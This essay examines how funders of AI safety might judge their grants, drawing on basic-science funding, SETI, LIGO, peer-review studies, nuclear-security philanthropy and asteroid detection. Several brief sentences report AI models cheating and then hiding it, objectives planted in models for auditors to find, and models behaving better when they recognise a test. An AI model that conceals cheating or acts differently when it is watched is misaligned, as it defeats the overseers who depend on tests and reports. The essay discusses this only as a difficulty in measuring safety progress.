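Neither verdict depends on how dangerous AI is. If AI is about to kill everyone, the second passage is closer to the truth than the first, but its readers still have no good reason to believe it.

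Educational or charitable status doesn't show that a cause deserves a donor's money. American courts and the IRS have accepted a drag-racing strip, football half-time shows and jazz festivals as educational. A donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets learns almost nothing from the fact that both gifts are tax-deductible. Conversely, an English campaign for a new AI law might do enormous good and still not be a charity. A funder could adopt a stricter standard, but these rules don't require one.

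A careful, well-documented case can also be wrong. The argument for the heart drugs studied in the CAST trial would easily have passed the methodology test, but the drugs killed patients.

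## How do funders of basic research choose before results exist?

Scientists were asking for money without promising results long before anyone worked on AI safety. Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, wrote one of the best-known defences of this practice, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). In it, he recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner told him that Marconi had only added the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected radio waves in the 1880s, and neither had cared whether the work was useful.

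Flexner admitted that leaving curious people alone would waste money and support some "harmless cranks". He thought the gains would easily make up for it, but he illustrated this only with successes, as people do when they cite the Green Revolution, the pill and the polio vaccine. He also argued that knowledge, like music, is worth having even if nobody ever uses it. Donors to AI safety can hardly rely on this argument, since few would pay $160 million for alignment research that satisfied researchers' curiosity but didn't protect anyone.

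### Weinberg's criteria

US government spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought someone would soon have to choose between whole fields of science. His essay "Criteria for Scientific Choice" (1963), included in the National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, proposes two kinds of criteria for making that choice.

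Internal criteria concern how well a field does its work, meaning whether it is ready to make progress and whether its people are competent. Only experts in the field can judge this. External criteria concern why people outside the field should fund it. A field has technological merit if it serves a worthwhile practical aim, scientific merit if it helps neighbouring sciences, and social merit if it serves human welfare.

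Weinberg thought the external criteria mattered more, and that a field's own members were badly placed to apply them. Nothing seems quite as important to an expert in oceanography as oceanography. When a panel of such experts decides how much money the field should get, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Journal referees don't solve this problem, because they check whether a paper follows the field's rules and seldom ask whether the rules make sense. Weinberg wanted every panel to include people from neighbouring fields.

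He then graded five fields and ranked molecular biology highest. He thought high-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but that it contributed little to other sciences and essentially nothing to human welfare, while taking brilliant people whom other fields needed. (Buck Shlegeris makes much the same complaint about research on the inner mechanisms of AI models.) Victor Weisskopf was then running the particle physics laboratory CERN and had reason to object, but in Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters* (1964) he accepted all three external criteria.

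Weinberg also rated nuclear energy, his own field, highly, while admitting he was biased. He thought reactors able to supply energy for millions of years could be ready within 10 to 15 years, at a tenth of the cost of the manned space programme. More than 60 years later, such reactors supply hardly any of the world's electricity. Perhaps governments never made the effort he wanted, but his forecast is a good example of why he distrusted insiders.

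The table applies his criteria to AI safety. The answers are judgements, and people in the field would dispute some of them.

| Criterion | AI safety |
|---|---|
| Readiness | Good for some experiments, such as finding planted objectives; poor for controlling systems much more capable than people |
| Competence | Often high, but outsiders review little of the work |
| Technological merit | High, if the aim is AI that reliably does what people intend |
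| Scientific merit | Mixed; some of the work helps the rest of AI research |
| Social merit | Very high if the danger is real and the work reduces it |

Scientific merit is the most awkward of Weinberg's criteria to apply to AI safety. It rewards contributions to neighbouring fields, and the field closest to AI safety is research that makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would score very well on this criterion, but critics object to it because it contributed to that research.

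The behavioural sciences are the closest of Weinberg's five fields to AI safety. He thought their researchers were good and their subject deeply important, but he wasn't sure they knew how to attack their main problems. This didn't trouble him much, because the research was cheap. He was happy for society to support small-scale science with no external merit, as it supports artists, provided the work was competent and the field was ready. AI safety could once have been funded on those terms. But Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and skilled people are in short supply, so AI safety now has to meet the external criteria too.

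### Two long searches

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in the journal Nature that radio telescopes could already pick up signals from civilisations near other stars. They couldn't estimate the chance of success, but "if we never search, the chance of success is zero". The same is true of a search for ghosts, so this argument can justify only a cheap attempt. The astronomer Frank Drake, who had come up with the idea independently, made the first attempt in 1960, observing two stars for about 150 hours with equipment that cost some $2,000 to develop. He found nothing, but his work was the beginning of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

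Drake later wrote down what the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, depends on:

N = R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

R is the number of stars that form each year. The next five factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of suitable planets around each such star, and the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then the technology to communicate. L is how many years such a civilisation lasts. At a 1961 conference, scientists thought that each of the first six factors might lie between 0.1 and 1, and L between a few hundred and hundreds of millions of years. With L between 300 and 300 million years, those ranges give an N between 0.0003 and 300 million. Astronomers have since learned that planets are common, but nobody knows how long such civilisations last.

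NASA started a much larger search in October 1992, at a projected cost of $108 million over about a decade. Congress ended it a year later, after a senator complained that it had yet to "bag a single little green fellow". Veggeberg's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reports that congressional staff had already blamed SETI's "giggle factor" for its troubles. The Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Cosmos* adds that closing the programme eliminated few jobs in any powerful politician's district. Neither explanation concerns whether the search was worthwhile. Private donors took over, including Paul Allen of Microsoft, who gave $30 million for a telescope, and the investor Yuri Milner, who pledged $100 million. Their searches have not found a confirmed signal either.

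LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, also searched for many years without detecting any gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein predicted. A passing wave slightly stretches one of the detector's two 4-kilometre arms compared with the other, and lasers measure the difference. Physicists describe a wave's strength by its *strain*, the change in length divided by the length. A strain of 10⁻²¹ changes a 4-kilometre arm by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus.

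*"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection* (Saulson, 2019), a history by a physicist who worked on LIGO, describes how Joseph Weber built the first detectors without asking how sensitive they needed to be. By 1969 he was reporting that he had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors to check, and by 1974 none had found anything like his results.

The physicists who followed Weber worked out what to look for. In 1978 J. Paul Clark argued that the best target was pairs of neutron stars (the very dense remains of exploded stars) spiralling into each other. The strength of their gravitational waves follows from general relativity, which had already passed other tests, as Dawid would want. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) then paid for a design study and asked for engineering firms to check that the detector could be built. In 1983 the study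 estimated that a detector with a range of 150 megaparsecs (about 490 million light years) for such mergers would record around ten a year.

The detector that LIGO's planners proposed in 1989 could detect mergers only out to about 30 megaparsecs. A fifth of the distance means 1/125 of the volume, so by the 1983 estimate it would record about one merger every 12 years. It eventually ran at full sensitivity for about five years, so its chance of seeing any would have been roughly one in three. The planners wrote that this detector had "significant possibilities for detecting waves", and that if it found none, a better one would probably detect them later. Saulson finds it remarkable that a proposal so honest about its slim chances won approval. Matters of Gravity (2016), a physics newsletter, calls the NSF's decision a huge but "measured risk".

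The NSF could then track how close the detector came to its target sensitivity. An earlier issue of *Matters of Gravity* gives the goals as of December 1993, a strain of about 10⁻²¹ at first and 10⁻²³ eventually. The detector first ran in 2000. By summer 2002 it was good enough to match or beat earlier experiments, according to *Detector Description and Performance for the First Coincidence Observations*. In 2005 it reached the sensitivity its planners had promised, but it found no gravitational waves. Its replacement, designed to be ten times as sensitive, detected waves from two merging black holes in September 2015.

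SETI's instruments have also improved. Milner's project can detect in one second a signal that Drake would have needed 100,000 years to find. But nobody knows how strong an alien signal would be, or whether there is one, so astronomers can't tell how much closer these improvements have brought them to success. LIGO's physicists could judge their progress because they knew from a well-tested theory how sensitive the detector had to be.

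Much AI safety research is more like SETI in this respect. Researchers can measure and reduce how often a model cheats, but they have no theory of how low the rate has to be, or of whether a low rate in today's tests is evidence about a much more capable model. The measure can also improve while the problem gets worse, as happened when Google's model stopped mentioning its cheating. The closest equivalent to LIGO's sensitivity is probably auditors' success at finding objectives that other researchers have planted in a model, since outsiders can check the answer and make the test harder each year. But we lack a good reason to think that auditors who find planted objectives will also find accidental ones.

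### How well can reviewers pick winners?

Most science funders ask experts to score applications, and these scores are quite noisy. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, meaning that 18% to 29% of the variation in scores reflected differences between applications rather than between reviewers or circumstances.

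Averaging several independent reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the three to five reviews that these funders typically used, reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly call good, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. One reason may be that specialists know more about what could go wrong.

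Two people typically decide on an AI safety grant at Coefficient Giving. If they judged independently and were as reliable as the Norwegian reviewers, their combined judgement would have a reliability of about 0.3 to 0.45. They probably spend longer on each grant than a reviewer does, which should make their judgement more reliable. But the second person sees the first one's conclusions, so their agreement is less informative.

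*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, reports very high agreement among reviewers of a European Union research programme, and suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were so good. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree with each other, but their scores will barely help funders identify the best ones.

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health that had scored in the top 20%. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in how often other scientists later cited the work. If the agency had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of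 being funded, compared with 50% if the agency had chosen at random. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

An earlier study of over 130,000 grants, including many with poor scores, found that better scores did go with more citations. The two results are consistent if reviewers can recognise weak applications but can't rank the strong ones. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH's review centre, point out in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that the agency rarely funds applications with poor scores, chooses those exceptions for particular reasons, and negotiates with applicants to fix problems that reviewers have found. These practices make it harder to tell whether the scores were any good, and citations are only a proxy for valuable science.

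Fang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, in which reviewers pick the top 20% of applications and a random draw may decide which of those get funded. New Zealand's Health Research Council already does something similar for one type of grant. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the best ones. This fits the idea of having reviewers screen out weak applications before a lottery chooses among the rest, although the exact figures depend on the cutoff the researchers used.

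A lottery would save reviewers' time and leave less room for favouritism, which is a real concern in a field as small as AI safety. It would also give funders evidence they badly lack about what their money changes. If chance decided which of two equally promising groups of researchers got a grant, a funder could compare the groups five years later. The lottery should include only projects that reviewers think are unlikely to speed up AI, because a bad grant in this field could do harm, whereas in medicine it usually just wastes money. A lottery couldn't help a donor decide whether to fund AI safety at all, since it only chooses among applications that someone has already decided are worth funding.

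### Questions that nobody is ready to answer

Reviewers may also give too much weight to feasibility. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary researchers. One wants to know how well AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language, but has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner. The other wants to study a popular English-language system and already has data, measures and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always choose on that basis, past neglect of the small language will keep it poorly studied.

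Trattner and LaRosa think AI is making this worse. Now that anyone can produce a polished application, panels may rely more on preliminary data and track records, which partly reflect who got money earlier. They cite a Dutch study of early-career researchers whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for a grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, and the study did not find that research done with the first grant explained the difference.

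Trattner and co-authors propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve. Trattner runs a research centre in Norway that would presumably benefit, but the idea is sensible. The NSF's design study for LIGO was much the same. Preparation grants also reduce the conflict with Weinberg, who counted readiness in a field's favour, because an important question that nobody knows how to study can deserve a small grant to find out how before it deserves a large one.

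In AI safety, panels that reward readiness will favour experiments on today's models, which are plentiful and easy to test, over work on controlling much more capable systems. If panels instead rewarded the importance of the question, almost any proposal that mentions human extinction would do well. Keeping preparation grants small limits the money lost on weak proposals.

### Protection by a deadline

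Basic research can succeed just by finding something out. Resolution's announcement treats alignment research a little like this, because discovering what makes alignment hard would count as success. That discovery would be enough for a physicist, but it helps a donor who wants protection only if somebody acts on it, for example by solving the problem another way or by not building the dangerous system.

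Safety research also has to produce results in time to protect people. LIGO made its first detection 26 years after the 1989 proposal, but the delay did no harm because the black holes had merged long before anyone built a detector. Suppose a line of safety research has a 30% chance of succeeding within 30 years, and success is equally likely to come in any of those years. If people need the answer within five years, the chance of having it by then is only 5%. A funder who expects superintelligence that soon can't cite LIGO to justify slow research, and should prefer work that would be useful even if the researchers had to stop early. A funder who expects it in 2060 can wait longer for results.

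Flexner thought scientists were no more to blame for poison gas than for an earthquake, because politicians and soldiers had misused innocent discoveries. Even if this defence works for chemists, it doesn't excuse researchers who are trying to prevent harm from a technology and know that their findings may speed up its development.

In a second essay, from 1964, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same goal, not with pure science. He imagined a budget of $200 million a year to slow population growth in India. The money could fund research on better contraceptives, or it could buy and distribute existing ones. He saw this choice as a question of tactics that no general principle about science could settle. By the same reasoning, a donor who wants to reduce the danger from AI should compare alignment research with protecting models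 from theft or testing them before release, while a donor who wants to save lives by any means should compare it with bed nets.

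## What happened when funders asked hard-to-measure causes for progress?

Philanthropists were trying to prevent catastrophes long before most of them had heard of AI safety. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, began its work on global security in 1984 and gave $460 million over three decades to strengthen nuclear security, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. It then set a deadline, hired outside evaluators and decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field.

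The foundation's best-known success came early. After the Cold War, its grantees worked with Russian colleagues to reduce the danger from leftover Soviet weapons material. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the grantees helped create the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure that material. The source for this is Valerie Chang, who ran the foundation's nuclear work, so it is partly the foundation's own account of its influence.

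### MacArthur's big bet

In 2015 the foundation made nuclear risk one of four "big bets", time-limited programmes that aimed at transformative change. By June 2020 it had made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations. The foundation wanted every country to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed to make nuclear weapons, and to eliminate its stockpiles.

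A *theory of change* is a funder's account of how its grants will lead, step by step, to the result it wants. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) describes MacArthur's. The grants would pay for policy proposals, informal talks between countries and training for people in the field. This work would help stabilise the "nuclear regime" (the treaties, national policies and habits that restrain nuclear weapons) by 2025. Governments could then negotiate an agreement on weapons material by 2030.

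Both later steps depended on governments. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the foundation put more money into protecting existing treaties, but it did not significantly change its methods or the outcomes it expected. The 2025 date was based on the assumption that a president who supported the treaties would win in 2020 and would need the whole term to repair them.

Gienapp's team worked for ORS Impact, the firm MacArthur had hired to evaluate the programme. They interviewed and surveyed grantees, officials and other experts, analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear issues, and used data on stocks of weapons material. They had no comparison group and found it hard to isolate what the grants had contributed, so they looked for patterns that several sources supported.

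They credited grantees with a large stock of credible policy ideas and with keeping talks between hostile governments going. They also linked grantees to four national developments:

- The United States closed a plutonium facility in South Carolina.
- It also funded research on running naval submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons.
- Workable options emerged for Japan's surplus plutonium.
- Finland pursued long-term storage for nuclear material.

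But the regime was "considerably weaker" than when the programme began. The United States had left three major agreements, including the nuclear deal with Iran, and a proposed treaty to stop producing weapons material had stalled at the United Nations. Gienapp and colleagues called much of the progress palliative, meaning it had slowed a decline. They saw no clear path from the grants to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement by 2030, and could not tell whether this was because of the political climate, a gap in their data or a flaw in the theory of change.

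The foundation's website describes the results more generously, saying the evaluation found that grantees had a "significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". Gienapp and colleagues recorded ideas, conversations and a few national decisions, but they did not measure the risk. The numbers of nuclear weapons and of countries that own them had held steady, which was encouraging but hard to connect to the grants.

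The evaluation also can't show that philanthropy is powerless against nuclear war, though critics could read it that way. The MacArthur Foundation says in a summary that the evaluation did not assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' efforts in general, and that applying the findings more broadly would be "a misuse of this report".

### Leaving at a sensitive moment

MacArthur spent about $30 million on a closing phase. The largest share, $12.8 million, went to ten core organisations. Most of the rest paid for bringing in new people, challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence and studying the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

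The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws mainly on 62 interviews over 20 months. Its evaluators saw "good progress" in supporting the ten core organisations, although only about half of them had found any money to replace MacArthur's. They saw less progress on the other aims. Two years was too short to produce much research on deterrence. MacArthur had also been paying to recruit people into the field, which it was about to stop funding, and a few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, partly because money was short.

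The evaluators also concluded that the foundation had left at a "sensitive moment". In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and then threatened to use nuclear weapons. MacArthur made its final grant decisions that June, according to two of its programme officers, Kalionzes and Schlater.

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that private funders were giving nuclear security about $47 million a year, including roughly $15 million from MacArthur. Toma predicted a gap of only $5 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which also advises AI safety donors, expected to give about $10 million a year. She still expected a "massive, potentially irreversible" loss of experts, because many organisations had few other large funders.

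By 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York had become the field's largest private funder, according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). That April it launched a group of funders with $10.2 million to give over two years, which per year is about a third of what MacArthur used to give. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* reports that Longview is a member, so Toma may have already counted some of this money. The new group has not replaced MacArthur's funding, but these figures don't show how much funding for the whole field has shrunk.

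### Discipline or the wrong deadline?

MacArthur did several things critics want from AI safety funders. It set a goal and a target date, paid outsiders to check its progress, published their unflattering findings and acted on them. The closing grants gave organisations time to adjust.

The evidence probably mattered less to the decision than this account implies, because all four big bets were designed with an end date, as Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* explains. The foundation's 2020 review seems to have brought forward a planned exit.

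People in the field thought the foundation had drawn the wrong conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* calls it "puzzling" that MacArthur didn't change its goal and move the money to nuclear work with better prospects. I think the objection is a good one, even though the association had a financial interest in making it. It was receiving $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its budget.

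The $100.8 million would have prevented about 24,600 deaths if spent on bed nets, at GiveWell's figure of $4,100 per death averted. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the programme could have prevented as many deaths in expectation by lowering the chance of such a war by about 1 in 41,000, a change too small for any evaluator to detect.

The missing line of sight is also poor evidence that the grants failed to reduce the risk. Suppose the agreement on weapons material had a 5% chance if the grants were making war less likely, and a 2% chance if they weren't. Evaluators would then expect no agreement in 95% of cases if the grants were working and in 98% if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so the lack of an agreement should barely change their view of whether the grants were working.

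MacArthur therefore had good grounds for abandoning its goal, but the evaluation gave it little reason to leave the field. Leaving may still have been right if MacArthur had a better use for the money, which the evaluators were not asked to consider. A deadline makes sense for negotiating a treaty, but people may need to keep reducing the danger of nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist.

### The same evaluator, a gentler question

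Five years earlier, ORS Impact had evaluated a similar programme at the Hewlett Foundation, another large American funder. The programme made 128 grants worth $24.7 million between 2008 and 2014. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) is much more favourable than the MacArthur evaluation.

ORS Impact credits Hewlett with helping to build the campaign for New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Hewlett's grants allowed the Ploughshares Fund to coordinate researchers and advocates who had previously worked separately. ORS Impact doesn't claim that Hewlett alone got the treaty adopted. It also credits a Hewlett grantee with a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear power plants.

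However, Hewlett had set more than 100 policy targets, and ORS Impact thought the foundation was too focused on the "end game". Hewlett kept a treaty banning nuclear tests as a target even after some people in the field had concluded that the Senate would not consider it. Grantees also overlooked smaller gains. They first told interviewers that work on US-China relations had stalled, and only later mentioned that the two countries had moved towards a common language for discussing nuclear security. ORS Impact advised funders to track such interim changes.

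This is sensible advice, but interim gains are easy to find if an interviewer keeps asking for them. Of the 35 people ORS Impact interviewed, 26 were grantees, other funders, or Hewlett's own staff and advisers. Hewlett's programme officers had also judged that over 80% of grants met their targets. ORS Impact doubted that grantees' reports were candid, because grantees could lose their funding if they admitted failure.

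The two evaluations differ partly because ORS Impact asked a different question in each. For Hewlett, it asked where the money had made a difference, and deliberately avoided a verdict of success or failure. For MacArthur, it asked whether a distant goal was in reach. Similar work could easily do well on the first question and badly on the second. An AI safety funder that commissions an evaluation also has to choose between these questions, and readers should check which one it chose before they look at the answer.

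Other nuclear funders told ORS Impact that Hewlett's exit seemed abrupt and opaque, and that they felt blindsided by it. MacArthur handled its exit better, announcing its plans and paying for a closing phase, but its staff still concluded that a funder should plan its exit from the start.

### Open Philanthropy and criminal justice

In 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) stopped running its programme to reduce imprisonment in the United States. Over six years, the programme had given more than $130 million through hundreds of grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* praises the programme's influence and some "notable wins", but explains that GiveWell's top charities could do more good with the money.

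The foundation could make this comparison because it measured criminal justice work in years of imprisonment averted. It valued each year at $50,000 for prison and $100,000 for jail (where people mostly await trial or serve short sentences). It wanted benefits worth at least 100 times the grant, so it would pay up to $500 to avert a year in prison. In 2019, after GiveWell found more good uses for large sums, the foundation raised its bar for new programmes to roughly 1,000 times, which lowered that limit to $50.

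Chloe Cockburn, who led the programme, said in 2020 that she could show a return of about 250 times, or $200 for each year in prison averted. That was well above the old bar but below the new one. She thought the true return was closer to 1,000 times, because a year in jail might do $250,000 of harm and because political conditions were unusually favourable. The programme lost its place because the alternatives had improved, though its own work may have been going well.

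*A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022) argues that Open Philanthropy should have acted sooner. Sempere estimated the cost of a *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a year of life in good health. His inputs were mostly guesses, such as a 1% to 10% chance that $2 billion to $20 billion of campaigning would achieve large reforms.

| Use of the money | First published average, per QALY | Corrected figure, per QALY |
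|---|---|---|
| Reform of the whole system | $76,000 | $8,160 |
| An outstanding project, such as closing New York's Rikers Island jail | $5,000 | $837 |
| Cash transfers to poor people through GiveDirectly | $900 | $690 |
| Bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation | – | $245 |

Commenters pointed out that Sempere had averaged the possible costs per QALY instead of dividing the total cost by the expected number of QALYs. Suppose a $1 million project is equally likely to produce 10 QALYs or 1,000. The cost per QALY is either $100,000 or $1,000, which averages to $50,500. But the project produces 505 QALYs on average, so it costs only about $1,980 per expected QALY.

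Even after the correction, systemic reform looks about 33 times as expensive as bed nets. But the best projects now look almost as good as cash transfers, which weakens the case against the programme as a whole. Sempere's main estimates leave out the effects on crime and the cost of running prisons, which he calls one of their weakest points.

His complaint about timing depends less on these guesses. By his count, the foundation spent $200 million on the cause, half of it after publishing its doubts in 2019. It may have continued partly because it didn't want to cut grantees off suddenly. It had also described the programme as substantially a "bet on Chloe", and Sempere suspects that ending a bet on a person is awkward. Staff told him that they had entered the field because of promising early calculations and the chance to learn and to influence other money. Some outsiders suspected that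 the donors' politics had mattered more, and he couldn't determine whether they were right.

Sempere suggests paying critics to attack a new programme before it grows, and letting outsiders bet on whether the foundation will later regret a decision. Neither idea requires an efficacy metric, so an AI safety funder could try both. However, the bets would only predict the foundation's later opinion of its decision, and a funder may not regret its grants if it never learns whether they worked.

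The programme's staff moved to a new organisation, Just Impact. Open Philanthropy gave it about $50 million to spend over three and a half years, and five other donors committed $39 million, according to *Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice Work into a New Fund* (2021). Donors who still believed in the work could therefore keep funding it. Open Philanthropy's parting grant was about 38% of its earlier spending, compared with 30% for MacArthur's.

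The rule that ended the criminal justice programme could not have ended AI safety funding. The foundation compared criminal justice with bed nets on one scale because both belonged to its work on health and wellbeing. It kept causes aimed at the far future, such as AI safety, separate under a policy it calls *worldview diversification*, which divides money among moral outlooks instead of ranking all grants together. Sempere has the impression that this policy became a "peace pact" that discouraged comparisons between causes. A funder can reasonably decline a comparison that rests on guesses, but its AI safety programme then does not face the kind of test that criminal justice failed.

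### The catastrophe that people can count

Asteroid impacts are a catastrophic risk with a good metric. In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to search for near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or some 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) lists 873, with an estimated 50 still to find, so about 95% have now been found.

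Progress on smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but Astronomy's *We still can't protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids* points out that it didn't authorise any extra money. NASA had found 24% by 2014, when the search had one full-time employee, and about 45% by December 2025. In *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, the agency's internal watchdog, NASA OIG, expects a new space telescope to reach the 90% target 10 to 12 years after its launch in 2028.

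NASA will therefore probably meet its target almost 20 years late. Yet the delay is a reason to give the search more money, since anyone can see that the work is succeeding and roughly how much remains. MacArthur gave up on its goal ten years before the deadline, with no comparable count to show that continuing would succeed.

The asteroid metric works because the number of asteroids to find is fairly fixed, and astronomers can estimate it before finding them all. One method is to check how often a new survey picks up asteroids already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids it detects are already catalogued, the catalogue of large asteroids is probably about 95% complete, provided the missing ones aren't much harder to see.

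Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can also tell whether it is dangerous, because they can use well-tested physics to predict its path. According to NASA, no known asteroid wider than 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next 100 years. If the 50 large asteroids not yet found are no more dangerous than those already found, the search has removed about 95% of the risk of a large impact without warning. The largest asteroids are also the easiest to spot, as ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* notes, so astronomers ruled out much of the worst danger first.

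The metric has limits. Between August and December 2025, the number of known asteroids wider than 140 metres fell by 30, presumably because astronomers revised their size estimates. Finding an asteroid also doesn't stop it. NASA changed the path of a small one in 2022, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that humanity currently has no way to deflect one that threatens a city.

Nuclear risk has some of these features. The number of warheads worldwide fell from 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000 in 2015. But we can't predict from the laws of physics whether a government will use the rest, so the danger can grow even when there are fewer warheads.

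AI safety funders have even less to count. Anthropic's search of its transcripts found four serious incidents, but nobody knows how many ways a model could fail, or what share of those ways the four incidents represent. Developers also keep building new models, which may fail in new ways.

An AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test, whereas an asteroid doesn't react to a telescope. The most capable models may be best at recognising tests, so researchers could find the most dangerous failures last.

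## Who may decide that a cause matters, and to whom do they owe reasons?

When Open Philanthropy left criminal justice reform in 2021, no voter or customer could overrule it. A government that moved $100 million from one cause to another would have to defend the change at the next election. So even if a foundation reasons well about AI, people who disagree can still ask why its founders should decide.

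### Foundations as experimenters

The political theorist Rob Reich accepts much of this complaint. Foundations let rich people turn money into influence over public life, and the United States gives them tax breaks for doing so. "Foundations are plutocratic," he writes, as quoted in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to his essay on foundations.

Reich defends foundations anyway, because they can try things that governments and companies won't. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need something to sell, while a foundation can wait twenty years and accept that most of its projects fail. According to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Reich thinks foundations should aim at such long-term experiments, which he calls *discovery*. He also values *pluralism*, since foundations can pay for public goods that the majority overlooks.

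This defence covers only foundations that experiment. One that avoids risk, or pays for what governments already do, gives the public little in return for its privileges. The public also needs to see how an experiment turned out to decide whether to adopt the result.

AI safety funders easily met the first condition in the early years, when few governments took much interest in the subject. The second is harder to meet. Governments can take up some of the work, as the UK AI Security Institute now does by testing models, but the public can't judge the experiment as a whole because nobody can show that a decade of grants lowered the chance of catastrophe. The argument from patience is also weaker for funders who expect superintelligence within a few years. They can still argue that governments neglect the problem, but they don't have time for a twenty-year experiment.

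*Perpetual Giving Machines*, another reply to Reich, published in Boston Review, accepts that foundations should outlast elections and business cycles but doubts that they should last forever. It suggests that a foundation's mission can help determine how long it lasts. An AI safety fund presumably has less reason than most to plan for the next century.

Independent funders can also help the public find out who is right. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* describes a hypothetical case in which the Gates Foundation backs an alternative to the government's policy on testing teachers. If the government's policy turns out to be better, trying the alternative will have made that clearer. Similarly, philanthropists who searched hard for dangers in AI and found little would have done the public a service.

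That only works if researchers feel free to report good news. The same reply warns that universities that depend on a foundation may start to choose staff and subjects by the foundation's standards instead of academic ones. It recommends keeping donors off the boards that make these decisions, and perhaps requiring foundations to win a little public support in return for their tax breaks. AI safety needs such protections more than most fields, because one foundation pays for so much of the research and for some of the journalists who write about it.

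Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* objects that calling foundations unaccountable defines accountability too formally. Federal judges don't face elections either, yet informal pressures influence them, and foundations also have critics and reputations. But Sempere's critical review of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme came out in 2022, after the programme had left the organisation. Critics like him can embarrass a foundation, but a donor who is sure of being right can ignore them.

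### The democratic objection

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in an interview with the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, that whether the recipients are better off is only one of the questions to ask about a gift. According to a review quoted by Access Philanthropy, her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices* objects that elite philanthropy can be an exercise of plutocratic power and can be *paternalistic*, meaning that donors decide what is good for people who could decide for themselves. The review adds that society's deference to donors discourages people from comparing one donation with another.

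If she is right, even a perfect efficacy metric wouldn't make a cause legitimate. The $276 million for bed nets will probably prevent tens of thousands of deaths, but foreign analysts chose nets for Congolese families, some of whom might have preferred cash. Those families can at least choose not to use the nets, whereas nobody can opt out of a national AI policy or an AI race that safety research helped to speed up.

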